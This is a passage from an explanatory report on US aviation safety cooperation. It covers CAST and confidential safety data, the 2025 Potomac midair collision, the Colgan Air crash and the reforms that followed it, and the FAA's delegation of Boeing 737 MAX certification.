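| Pilots | Professional crews | Professionals and private owners | Students, amateurs and professionals |
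| How remedies reach pilots | Company procedures and training, often backed by FAA rules | Toolkits, bulletins and videos | Newsletters, seminars and courses |

An airline executive who agrees to a measure at CAST can order the company's crews to follow it, but a pilots' association can only try to persuade its members. Elliott calls this influence a "bully pulpit".

Airlines fly large fleets of similar aircraft and can spread the cost of a new device over many passengers. In general aviation, by contrast, aeroplanes were 40 years old on average in 2009, and owners usually have to pay for improvements themselves. Participants in the early general aviation work doubted that the FAA would pay for its share of the remedies.

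Differences within general aviation suggest that professional crews and better-funded operations matter a great deal to safety. GAO found that corporate flights accounted for 14 percent of the hours but only about 1 percent of the fatal accidents, while amateur-built aeroplanes accounted for 4 percent of the hours and 21 percent of the fatal accidents. Per hour, amateur-built aeroplanes had roughly 70 times as many fatal accidents as corporate flights. The FAA's general operating rules and the joint committee covered both groups, so neither can explain most of the gap. Corporate operators also tend to have more capable aircraft, so the gap can't all be due to their crews.

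### Is a joint team enough by itself?

The helicopter record is good evidence that it is not. IHST had CAST's method and target, support from manufacturers and regulators, and more than 500 volunteers, yet the accident rate improved slowly after the early correction to flight hours. Private flying is a weaker test, because its committee never attempted an 80 percent cut and didn't adopt CAST's full process until 2011.

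Neither case shows which missing factor mattered, because small operators often lack recorders, professional crews, money and close supervision all at once, and IHST also chose a much broader task than CAST did. The joint work may still have helped, even though IHST missed its 80 percent target. Tom Judge, who ran an air ambulance service and worked with the American helicopter team, believed that safety would have been worse without it. Nobody can check this, since there was no similar group of operators outside the programme. The recent fall in private flying's accident rate suggests that a sector can improve while its joint committee relies on voluntary measures.

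US airlines were already much safer than general aviation before CAST began. In 1988–97, US commercial aviation had 0.058 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, about a twentieth of the general aviation rate in 1999. The airlines also already had professional crews, flight recorders and strict federal rules, and CAST's method may depend on these.

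## Confidential safety data and the 2025 collision near Washington

An airliner's flight recordings are useful even when nothing goes wrong, and CAST came to need them more as crashes became rare. The FAA announced in an order, *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Safety Enhancements* (2005), that CAST would shift its focus to incidents and other precursors, the events that tend to come before a crash.

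On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, killing 67 people. Government and industry already had records of thousands of close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes at that airport.

### How airlines and the FAA collect warning signs

An airline can copy the recordings from its routine flights and use software to find unusual events, such as an overly fast approach or a cockpit alarm. The FAA calls this flight operational quality assurance, or FOQA. The recordings show what an aircraft did but rarely why, so airlines also ask their staff.

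Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots and other employees report hazards and their own mistakes. A panel from management, the union and the FAA reviews each report, and nobody may discipline an employee on the basis of a report the panel accepts. The panel rejects reports that involve gross negligence, apparent crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme. The NTSB's final report on the collision, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes these rules.

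Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) pools the results. It grew from 42 participating organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. It can draw on hundreds of thousands of staff reports, recordings from more than 32 million flights and FAA radar data from more than 120 million. The MITRE Corporation, a contractor, removes details that identify a company or person, combines the data and shows participants the totals on dashboards, so an airline can compare its own record with everyone else's.

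| Record | Who supplies it | Who could see it before the collision | Limit on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight recordings | Airlines | The airline; ASIAS, which gives participants combined figures | No FAA penalties, except for criminal or deliberate acts |
| Airline staff reports | Mostly pilots | The airline and its review panel; ASIAS, as above | No discipline for accepted reports |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Controllers | The FAA's air traffic branch; ASIAS | No discipline for accepted reports |
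| Controllers' mandatory reports | Controllers | The FAA's air traffic branch; ASIAS; the NTSB on request | None of this kind |
| NASA's reporting system | Anyone in aviation | The public, with identities removed | No use in FAA enforcement |
| Radar records | The FAA | The FAA's air traffic branch; ASIAS for some | None of this kind |

ASIAS had identified some risk of collision between aeroplanes and helicopters close to where the aircraft later collided, around two bridges north of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport and one to the south. It identified this risk from the pattern of resolution advisories from airliners' collision avoidance systems. These systems issue a traffic advisory when another aircraft is near and a resolution advisory when the crew should climb or descend. They give no resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent, so ASIAS could not detect the same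 risk nearer the runways.

ASIAS also does not evaluate single events. PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner in the collision, told investigators that its data took three to six months to appear on the dashboards. The Transportation Department's inspector general found progress in audits of the programme in 2013 and 2021. The 2013 audit also found that FAA inspectors had only limited access to the data, and the 2021 audit found that the FAA still needed to improve how it predicted, prioritised and communicated risks.

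### The legal shield

Federal law lets the FAA withhold safety information that people or companies supply voluntarily, and Part 193 of the aviation rules sets out the procedure. The FAA must first publish an order explaining why disclosure would discourage people from supplying the information and why withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety duties. Once the order takes effect, the FAA can refuse to release the information to people who request it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records.

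The 2005 order applied this to CAST. It protects information on whether a company has carried out a CAST measure, its progress and the results. It also protects information about emerging threats, including flight recordings and staff reports that CAST uses for diagnosis. The FAA may still publish summaries without names, and may release information to explain a rule change. Only three people or organisations commented on the draft. One thought CAST had finished its work. The other two supported the order, and one of them, from industry, warned that without it "some carriers may choose not to participate in CAST".

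In August 2025, six months after the collision, the FAA proposed similar protection for all of USAST, CAST's parent body, which grew out of the board that ran ASIAS. According to the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025), a hazard in the team's registry would stay secret until the team had validated it and approved its publication. The National Air Transportation Association, which represents aviation businesses, backed the plan in *FAA Seeks Comments on Proposed Order to Protect Safety-Critical Information* (2025).

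The final order came out on 28 October 2026. It protects safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information about how members carry out recommended improvements, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026). The protection can last indefinitely, but it excludes information about possible crimes, intentional falsification, reckless conduct, substance abuse and certain other misconduct. NASA's reporting system continues separately.

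### Whether secrecy produces reports

The main argument for this protection is that without it people would keep quiet about mistakes, and the FAA would lose warnings it cannot get elsewhere. Airline staff filed 16,116 reports concerning National Airport between February 2020 and October 2024, which is consistent with this argument. But nobody knows how many they would have filed with less protection, and the FAA's case in 2005 and 2025 relied on what companies said they would do.

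Protection from blame is also not enough by itself to get pilots to report hazards. Army helicopter crews around Washington told investigators they felt comfortable raising safety concerns, yet the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Research cited by the NTSB gives other reasons pilots don't report, including the effort of filling in the form and doubt that anything will change.

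The objection to protecting this information from disclosure is that outsiders have to take the team's word for its results. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a pilot's report of their own mistake than for an airline's progress on a safety measure it has agreed to adopt. GAO complained in 2000 that CAST's tracking of such commitments lacked detail. Under the 2005 order, even a detailed tracking system could be closed to passengers, journalists and researchers. The FAA answers that the measures are voluntary, so companies could stop telling it what they had done if the information were made public.

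### What happened over the Potomac

PSA Flight 5342, a regional jet flying for American Airlines, approached National Airport from the south on a clear night with 64 people on board. The controller asked the crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, and they agreed. The new approach took them across the Potomac, where an Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying south along Route 4, a published helicopter path.

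Helicopters on Route 4 were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below an aeroplane on a normal descent to runway 33, and the gap would shrink if the helicopter flew further out over the river. An altimeter could be wrong by 75 feet and still pass the crew's check on the ground, according to Aviation International News' *Task Group* (2026).

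The helicopter crew twice told the controller they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it by sight. About 17 seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment and blocked the instruction. The airliner's crew got a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact but no command to climb, because they were below 900 feet for much of that time. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

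The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first in its statement of the probable cause. The FAA had placed the helicopter route too near the approach path, had not regularly reviewed its routes and data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The air traffic system also relied too much on pilots seeing and avoiding one another. Other causes included the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the workload of a controller handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors. The NTSB listed the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor.

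### What the records contained

| Record | Period | Close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Airline staff reports | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 of 16,116 reports |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 of 520 reports |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 of 172,518 reports |
| NASA's reporting system | 1988–2024 | 33 reports |
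| Flight recordings | 2021–24 | 5,328 traffic advisories and 78 resolution advisories |
| Radar data that ASIAS analysed | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 encounters, of which 85 were very close |
| Radar tracks on Routes 1 and 4 | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | None |

The number 85 appears twice by coincidence. In the first row, it is the number of reports by airline staff. In the radar data, it is the number of times an airliner and a helicopter came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These encounters happened about twice a month, or once in every 11,000 airline take-offs and landings, and the airliner was arriving in every case.

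The larger figure of 15,214 counts every time a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Not all of these were near misses. Helicopter pilots around Washington routinely kept clear of airliners by sight, which the rules allowed, and radar cannot show whether they were doing so. But the figure shows how often safety depended on one pilot seeing another aircraft. The NTSB cites flight-test research in which pilots who had no warning of a conflicting aircraft mostly noticed it only when it was within one or two nautical miles.

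Nobody had been tracking such encounters before the collision. ASIAS produced both radar counts afterward, at the investigators' request or for their use. Price (2026), who led the NTSB's safety data group, reported in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first and later estimates conflicted. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, so different offices could get different totals for the same airspace.

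National Airport looked safer than average by one common measure. Aircraft near it received 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. The airport ranked 114th of 257, so an analyst using that list to decide where to look would have started with other airports.

### Who could see the danger

The FAA's air traffic branch had the broadest access to data, with radar, controllers' reports and some of the airlines' information. ASIAS had access to most of the civil data but did not monitor the radar encounters. The airlines had access to much less. PSA saw its own pilots' reports and recordings and the combined figures from ASIAS, but it had no access to the radar measures and had not identified an unusual risk of collision with helicopters. It did know about problems on the ground at National Airport and had warned its crews about places where taxiing could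 be hazardous.

The pilots' union ALPA, a CAST member, told investigators that it knew of no safety data showing a raised risk of midair collision at the airport. The controllers' union, also a member, reviewed reports with the FAA and 35 airlines, but those reviews did not reveal the danger either. The union had no such arrangement with any military operator.

The Army did not take part in ASIAS, although the Defense Department had held a seat on CAST from the beginning. That seat therefore did not guarantee that the Army, which flew helicopters near the airport, would contribute data or see anyone else's. Military flights made up 79 percent of helicopter traffic on the routes near the airport in the 13 months before the collision.

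Even the NTSB, the country's independent accident investigator, had restricted access. Under a 2012 agreement, it may ask ASIAS only about specific US airline accidents, the programme's board must approve each request, and the NTSB may not publish what it gets without the board's consent. It therefore could not have searched the pooled data for dangerous airports before the collision. Afterwards, it received summaries of the staff reports, without identifying details.

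In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy gave Congress the Board's full analysis. The NTSB concluded that limited access to the data, and limited use of it, had made it harder for government and industry to find the hazard. It asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and to publish a database of all such encounters and where they occurred.

That remedy would be compatible with the strongest argument for secrecy, which is that pilots may stop reporting their mistakes if strangers can read the reports. Radar keeps recording no matter what the FAA publishes, and the agency could release the location of every close encounter and the distance between the aircraft without exposing anyone who had volunteered information.

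### Data that nobody collected

The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters for safety. Defense Department policy required such a programme, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to pay for it. Radar later showed that 260 of 523 flights along the part of Route 4 where the collision happened, or 49 percent, had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The NTSB thought Army safety staff would probably have noticed this if they had analysed their own flights.

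The airlines' safety data also had gaps. About half the airliners using the airport did not save traffic advisories in the recordings that airlines analyse. A descending crew gets no resolution advisory below 900 feet, so those recordings might contain no sign of a close encounter below that height. PSA required its pilots to report resolution advisories but not traffic advisories.

The helicopter operators often did not know they had caused an alarm. If a helicopter has no collision avoidance system, its pilot may never learn that an airliner had to climb to avoid it. The FAA had no regular process for telling the operator afterwards. One operator changed its procedures when it learned of its part in such events, so the information could have helped other operators too.

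Because of these gaps, the Army and the airlines did not see the danger. The gaps do not explain why the FAA missed it, because its own radar had recorded both the close encounters and the altitude violations.

### Data that nobody analysed

The FAA had built a system to find dangerous encounters automatically. It scans radar data for aircraft that come within about eight nautical miles of each other, then scores each pair by how far apart they are, how close they are likely to get and how fast they are closing. Staff review the pairs with the most worrying scores. From June 2022 to May 2025, the system picked out 874 encounters around National Airport, and the reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision.

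Pilots and controllers were voluntarily reporting close calls during the same period, but the reviewers did not normally look up those reports. They concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule, which was the wrong test because the danger at this airport came largely from a practice the rules allowed. A manager also acknowledged that two reviewers might judge the chance of a collision differently.

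Another FAA system could reconstruct whole flight paths from radar, but the agency used it mainly to study efficiency and had not used it to track close encounters or helicopters that flew too high. In 2022 the FAA introduced a process for examining patterns of risk at individual airports, then withdrew it after three months for revision. The agency was supposed to review its helicopter routes every year, but it could not produce any record of having done so for Washington.

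The FAA already had the radar data, so secrecy does not explain these failures. But secrecy did make it less likely that someone else would notice what the agency had missed. Some evidence was public all along, including the reports in NASA's system. In an April 2024 report, an airline pilot described flying about 300 feet above a helicopter on approach and asked for better separation from the helicopters along the river.

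### Advice that the FAA rejected

The clearest failure was that the FAA did not act on advice from controllers. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the airport formed a working group on helicopters. The group proposed moving Route 4 or removing the section beside the airport, and it repeated this advice in later years. Members told investigators that senior managers never explained why the FAA did not adopt it.

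The group also suggested marking dangerous areas on the helicopter chart as "hotspots". The FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground. A contractor who inspected the tower's work also raised concerns about the routes with the tower's manager. In 2021 GAO called on the FAA to set up a way to exchange information with helicopter operators around Washington, but the airport had no formal process for this at the time of the collision.

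Moving the route would have had drawbacks, because police and medical helicopters needed a way past the airport, and the NTSB considered an alternative route critical. Still, the people who watched the traffic every day had identified the hazard and a remedy more than a decade before the accident, without any pooled national data. Their managers already had enough reason to investigate, though better statistics would have strengthened the case.

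The FAA had also turned down advice from the NTSB, which had argued since 2008 for ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and shows them to the pilot. Congress told the FAA in 2012 to start writing a rule for busy airspace but repealed the instruction in 2018. In November 2024, less than three months before the collision, the FAA repeated that its existing requirements were adequate. In an NTSB simulation of the accident, a system of this type first alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact, 40 seconds earlier than the warning they received.

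After two midair collisions in 2015, the NTSB asked the FAA and three private companies that run control towers to train controllers using the accidents as case studies. The companies did so, but the FAA declined, saying it preferred to reinforce good practice in other ways.

### The FAA as partner, regulator and operator

CAST relies on the FAA to act when voluntary cooperation is not enough. In this case the FAA was also the operator that needed correcting. One branch certifies airlines and supports ASIAS, while another, the Air Traffic Organization, runs the control towers. The FAA created a separate office in 2004 to oversee that organization, but the danger on Route 4 persisted for another two decades.

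The FAA also required more of airlines than of its own air traffic managers. An airline that finds a hazard must notify anyone else who could help reduce it. The air traffic branch's procedure for local hazards involved only its managers and union representatives and did not require them to consult airlines or the Army. Some employees feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final.

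If an airline had ignored repeated warnings like these, the FAA could have restricted its flights. Nobody in CAST had that power over the FAA. The NTSB could make recommendations and Congress could pass a law, but the other CAST members could only try to persuade the agency. They would have had difficulty doing so because they had not been shown the radar evidence.

### What had changed by late 2026

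The FAA restricted helicopter flights around the airport immediately after the collision, and on 14 March 2025 it removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. It also stopped using runway 33 during the few helicopter operations still allowed nearby. The NTSB judged that these steps went further than it had asked. The FAA later removed all of Routes 4 and 6 and added a new helicopter path with a defined width.

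Wider reforms took longer. In April 2025 the FAA published a study that used radar data and cockpit alarms to find possible conflicts on helicopter routes at other airports. That November it finished a nationwide audit of its helicopter charts, and it aimed to complete the corrections by 29 October 2026. It also announced a single agency-wide safety management system and told the NTSB that it now supported requiring ADS-B In. The Army ordered checks of its aircraft's transponders and improved its database for near-miss reports.

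A committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found in November 2026 that serious problems remained. Aviation International News reported that one member had examined the tower's handling of helicopters four times. It said that in the latest recordings, which covered four days, controllers had assigned no altitudes to helicopters and about half the time had not given proper clearances.

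The documents on helicopter altitudes were also inconsistent. Since the accident, the FAA had put "should" before every altitude on the Washington helicopter chart, which in FAA usage makes the altitudes optional. The Army's 2007 agreement with the FAA still treated them as mandatory.

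## Reforms forced from outside after the Colgan Air and Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Bereaved families and Congress have twice changed American aviation law on matters that CAST had not settled. The first followed the crash of a regional airliner near Buffalo in 2009. The second followed the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX jets in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people.

### The crash near Buffalo

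On the night of 12 February 2009, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The regional airline Colgan Air was operating the plane for Continental as Flight 3407.

The crew had turned on a setting for icy conditions that triggers the stall warning at a higher speed, but they had planned to land at 118 knots, 20 knots below the minimum for ice. At about 131 knots the control column began to shake, warning that the wing could soon lose lift. Ice had hardly affected the aircraft, and the captain could have recovered by lowering the nose and adding power. He added power but pulled the nose up, which caused the stall, and then resisted a device that pushed the nose down. The aircraft hit the house 27 seconds after the warning began.

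The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) gives the captain's response as the probable cause. It also blames both pilots for failing to watch their speed and for chatting during the descent, the captain for managing the flight badly, and Colgan for inadequate procedures on approach speeds in icing conditions.

The pilots' training had conformed to standard industry practice, according to an NTSB presentation. Pilots learned to recover at the first warning of a stall while losing as little height as possible. But they did not practise responding to an unexpected stall, or recovering from a full one, which requires pushing the nose down and accepting the loss of height.

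The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots but could not establish how much it contributed to the crash. The first officer, who had earned $15,800 in the previous year, had travelled overnight from Seattle on two cargo flights, and other staff saw the captain asleep in the crew room that morning. Of Colgan's 137 pilots based at Newark, 93 described themselves as commuters, and 29 had addresses at least 1,000 miles away.

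The captain had failed three FAA flight tests before Colgan hired him and had told the company about only one. He failed another in 2007 while training to become a captain.

### What CAST had planned for loss of control

CAST had a training plan for loss-of-control accidents six years before the Colgan Air crash. The Loss of Control Joint Safety Implementation Team's *Implementation Plan for Training* (2003) covered stalls, icing and recovery from unusual positions. It aimed for every Part 121 airline to add this training within about three years. It encouraged airlines to include simulator practice and recommended that the FAA make the classroom part compulsory.

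The plan also listed what could go wrong. Airlines might ignore the material or "might not accept the potential costs" of the training. Companies that built or flew straight-wing aircraft, such as the Q400, might be reluctant to write a training guide for them to match the existing one for swept-wing jets.

Even full compliance with CAST's plan might not have saved Flight 3407. CAST wanted simulator exercises to stay within the aircraft's certified limits, because simulators reproduced full stalls poorly and unrealistic practice could teach bad habits. But the plan did stress recognising a stall early, and the Colgan crew's first error was failing to do so.

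The bigger delay was at the FAA. According to CAST's plan, the agency expected to propose new training rules by the end of 2001, but it didn't publish its proposal until January 2009, a month before the Colgan Air crash.

Other voluntary measures had spread slowly. In 2006 the FAA issued a safety alert advising airlines to give extra training and supervision to pilots who kept failing tests, as Colgan's captain had. In October 2009 the agency reported that 29 of 82 airlines had such a programme, including only 6 of the 27 regional ones. A second FAA review in January 2010 found complete programmes at 62 airlines, so the first count may have been too low, or airlines may have acted quickly after the crash. The NTSB judged such alerts ineffective because nobody had to check or record how an airline responded.

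Few regional airlines analysed their routine flight recordings either. The NTSB, an independent investigator, thought compulsory programmes would make flying safer. But it agreed with CAST's members that the programmes depended on confidentiality, which the law did not guarantee if airlines had to share the data with the FAA.

### The families' campaign

Relatives of the victims lobbied Congress for 17 months, according to MPR News' *Congress OKs Oberstar-sponsored overhaul of airline pilot rules* (2010). They could point out that regional carriers had been involved in all of the last six fatal US airline accidents, and that pilots' performance had contributed to four of them. The NTSB's chair, Deborah Hersman, also supported them and complained that the FAA had not acted on her agency's advice. "It's the same thing over and over again," she told reporters, as quoted in AVweb's *NTSB Concludes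 Pilot's Actions Caused Colgan Crash*.

The FAA first tried a joint approach, issuing a "Call to Action" in June 2009 that asked airlines and unions to work with it on pilot training and other improvements. The Families of Continental Flight 3407 wanted binding rules and set out their demands in their *Gameplan for Aviation Safety Improvements*. Congress adopted many of these demands in the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010, which became law on 1 August 2010. The bill also extended the FAA's funding, so legislators had a second reason to pass it quickly.

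| The families' demand | What Congress required | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,500 flight hours for every airline pilot | An airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours | August 2013 |
| New limits on duty and better rest | An FAA rule within a year | January 2014, for passenger airlines |
| Better training | A final version of the FAA's 2009 training proposal | Most airlines had until March 2019 for full-stall training |
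| A central database of pilots' records | An FAA database that airlines must check before hiring | Fully in September 2024 |
| Compulsory safety management, including flight data analysis and staff reporting | Compulsory safety management, but only an FAA plan to spread the other programmes | March 2018 for safety management |

The training rule did what CAST had asked for in 2003 and also required airline pilots to practise full stalls in simulators. CAST's specialists had identified the need correctly, but finishing the rule took a crash and an act of Congress. CAST returned to the subject in 2010, and its new implementation team proposed 11 more measures in June 2013, covering training, operations and aircraft design.

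### Who objected to the new rules

Trade groups mainly objected to the law's cost and speed. The National Air Transportation Association titled its 2010 notice to members *Safety Bill Passes Congress; Imposes Significant Burden On All Pilot Employers*. The Aeronautical Repair Station Association complained in *Safety Provisions Include Airline Mandates* that airlines had to obey some provisions at once, without the usual public consultation.

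FAA chief Randy Babbitt doubted the 1,500-hour requirement. According to AVweb's *Bill Sets 1500-Hour Minimum For Commercial 121 Pilots (Corrected)*, he thought hours alone did not prove a pilot's competence and preferred to change specific training rules. Babbitt had once led the pilots' union ALPA, so his doubts did not simply reflect the airlines' interests.

Airlines and pilots' unions had disagreed about fatigue for much longer. The FAA proposed new limits in 1995, met strong opposition and never finished the rule. In 2009 it asked a committee of airlines and unions to recommend new limits, but they could not agree on several of the main ones. Many of the same organisations sat on CAST, which needs consensus, so it could hardly have settled a question on which its members had been deadlocked for 14 years.

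The final rule guaranteed pilots ten hours of rest between duties, with the chance to sleep for eight. It left out cargo airlines because the FAA calculated that the costs of including them would exceed the benefits. The UPS pilots' union sued over the exclusion. The rule also set no limit on commuting, so a pilot could still cross the country overnight before reporting for work. Pilots and airlines shared a general duty to ensure pilots were fit to fly, but this only partly solved the problem of fatigue from commuting, which had been the most visible one at Colgan.

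Industry groups criticised the new rules in early 2014. Scott Maurer, whose daughter died on Flight 3407, replied that airlines had had more than two years to prepare, according to SMART's *Flight 3407 families call out regional airlines*.

### Whether the 1,500-hour rule made flying safer

Before the law, a first officer needed only a commercial licence, which takes about 250 hours. The new rule makes exceptions for military pilots, who can qualify with 750 hours, and graduates of approved aviation degrees, who need 1,000 or 1,250. Senator Gillibrand's office and other supporters in Congress argued that the rule ensures pilots have the best skills and knowledge before they fly an airliner.

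The Colgan crash gives the rule less support than its history suggests. The captain had 3,379 hours and the first officer 2,244, both well above the new minimum, and none of the NTSB's 46 findings concerned their total hours. The rule would still have kept Colgan from hiring either pilot when it did, since the captain had only 618 hours at the time and the first officer was 30 hours short of the minimum. The captain would have had to gain nearly 900 more hours elsewhere, and he might have given up or become a better pilot. But he might also have spent those hours in small aircraft in good weather, without fixing his weak instrument flying.

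The accident record since then does not show whether the extra hours made flying safer. US airlines had no crash that killed a passenger between February 2009 and August 2013, when the rule took effect. At the earlier average of about one such accident a year, the chance of going that long without one was about 1 percent, so safety had probably improved before the rule began. But airlines knew from 2010 that the rule was coming and may have started hiring more experienced pilots early. The new training, rest and safety management rules arrived over the following years, and nobody can separate their effects from those of the extra hours.

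Evidence from training mostly supports critics of the 1,500-hour rule. The Pilot Source Study, a series of surveys by American aviation universities, found that new regional pilots with fewer hours often did better in their airline training than those with more. But the universities sell the kind of structured education that the results support, and success in training is only a rough guide to safety. Europe lets first officers start with a small fraction of those hours, and its major airlines have a safety record close to the American one.

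Both sides also have money at stake, since regional airlines want a larger supply of pilots and unions gain bargaining power when pilots are scarce. Representative Sam Graves, who led an effort to loosen the rule, said Congress had acted on emotion. John Kausner, one of the bereaved fathers, agreed that it had been emotional for him, according to AviationPros' *Flight 3407 Families Renew Fight to Preserve Aviation Safety Measures*. Gillibrand blamed the pilot shortage on the airlines, which had received $54 billion in pandemic aid meant partly to keep their staff, according to AviationPros' *After 50 Died in Clarence, Flight 3407 Families Made Flying Safer*. Congress kept the 1,500-hour requirement when it renewed the FAA's powers in 2024.

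The families therefore won a training rule backed by strong evidence and an experience rule backed by much weaker evidence. Outside pressure overcame the resistance to both rules, but it was not a way to tell which was better, as CAST's scoring method is designed to be.

### How Boeing's staff acted for the regulator

The 737 MAX crashes involved a different kind of cooperation, the certification of aircraft designs. Before an airliner can carry passengers, the FAA must find that its design meets federal standards. The agency has too few engineers to check every calculation, so the law lets it delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees.

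For decades, the FAA appointed these engineers individually, and they reported directly to it. In 2009 Boeing adopted a newer system, organisation designation authorisation, in which the company chose and managed the staff who acted for the FAA. The agency could still choose to handle any item itself.

Delegation gives a company's employees part of the regulator's job on the company's own product, without the competitors, airlines and unions that take part in CAST. These employees know the design better than anyone at the FAA, but their managers have a schedule to meet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, a result the House transportation committee published in its September 2020 report on the 737 MAX.

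### How one faulty sensor could push the nose down

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward and higher. At steep angles they tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It lowered the nose automatically by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when the angle of attack and the g-force were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor could then activate it. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches, MCAS could activate again five seconds later.

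Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. In 2015, a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA asked whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but the company did not change the design.

Pilots did not know the system existed, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of their manual. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep the MAX similar to older 737s, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch.

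On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators also blamed poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. On the aircraft's previous flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had helped the crew stop the problem by cutting power to the stabiliser motor.

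The FAA then told airlines to remind their pilots of this procedure. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required, but at high speed they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They restored power, and MCAS activated again. China grounded the MAX the next day, European regulators followed, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March.

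### Deception or closeness

Investigators disagreed about how far delegation itself was to blame. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 panel of experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities, found that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The House committee went further and described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

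A committee appointed by the Transportation Department reached a more favourable view in January 2020. It concluded that the FAA had followed its process, that delegation generally worked well, and that ending it would not make aircraft safer. Its members included aviation industry veterans, and one of its leaders had been president of ALPA.

Deception also played a part. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had given misleading information about how MCAS worked to the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. Even a regulator that is not too close to a company can miss a hazard the company hides. But the FAA had relied on Boeing to tell it which changes mattered. It also kept the aircraft in service after its own analysts had predicted more crashes, a decision that the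 two pilots' deception cannot explain.

Congress had also helped weaken oversight. On 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, a law that manufacturers had lobbied for took effect and pushed the FAA to delegate more.

### What the 2020 law changed

Relatives of the victims, especially those from the Ethiopian flight, campaigned for a reversal. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law kept delegation but tightened it in several ways:

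- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot, and they face fines if they knowingly conceal it.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the review of critical design features.
- The FAA must approve each employee who acts for it at a large manufacturer, and the company may not interfere with that person's work.
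- Large manufacturers must have a safety management system.
- An independent panel had to review how Boeing and similar companies carried out delegated work.

That panel reported in February 2024, three years after the law passed, and found that Boeing's senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture. Boeing had reduced the conflict of interest for staff who acted for the FAA by reorganising to make retaliation against them harder, but the panel found that they could still face it.

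Congress also weakened one of its own requirements. The 2020 law gave manufacturers two years before any newly certified airliner would need a modern system for alerting crews to faults. Boeing could not get two more versions of the MAX approved in time. In December 2022 Congress exempted them, on the condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet.

### Why CAST's figures missed the 737 MAX

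CAST could recommend design features for future aircraft, but it had no role in certifying any particular model as safe.

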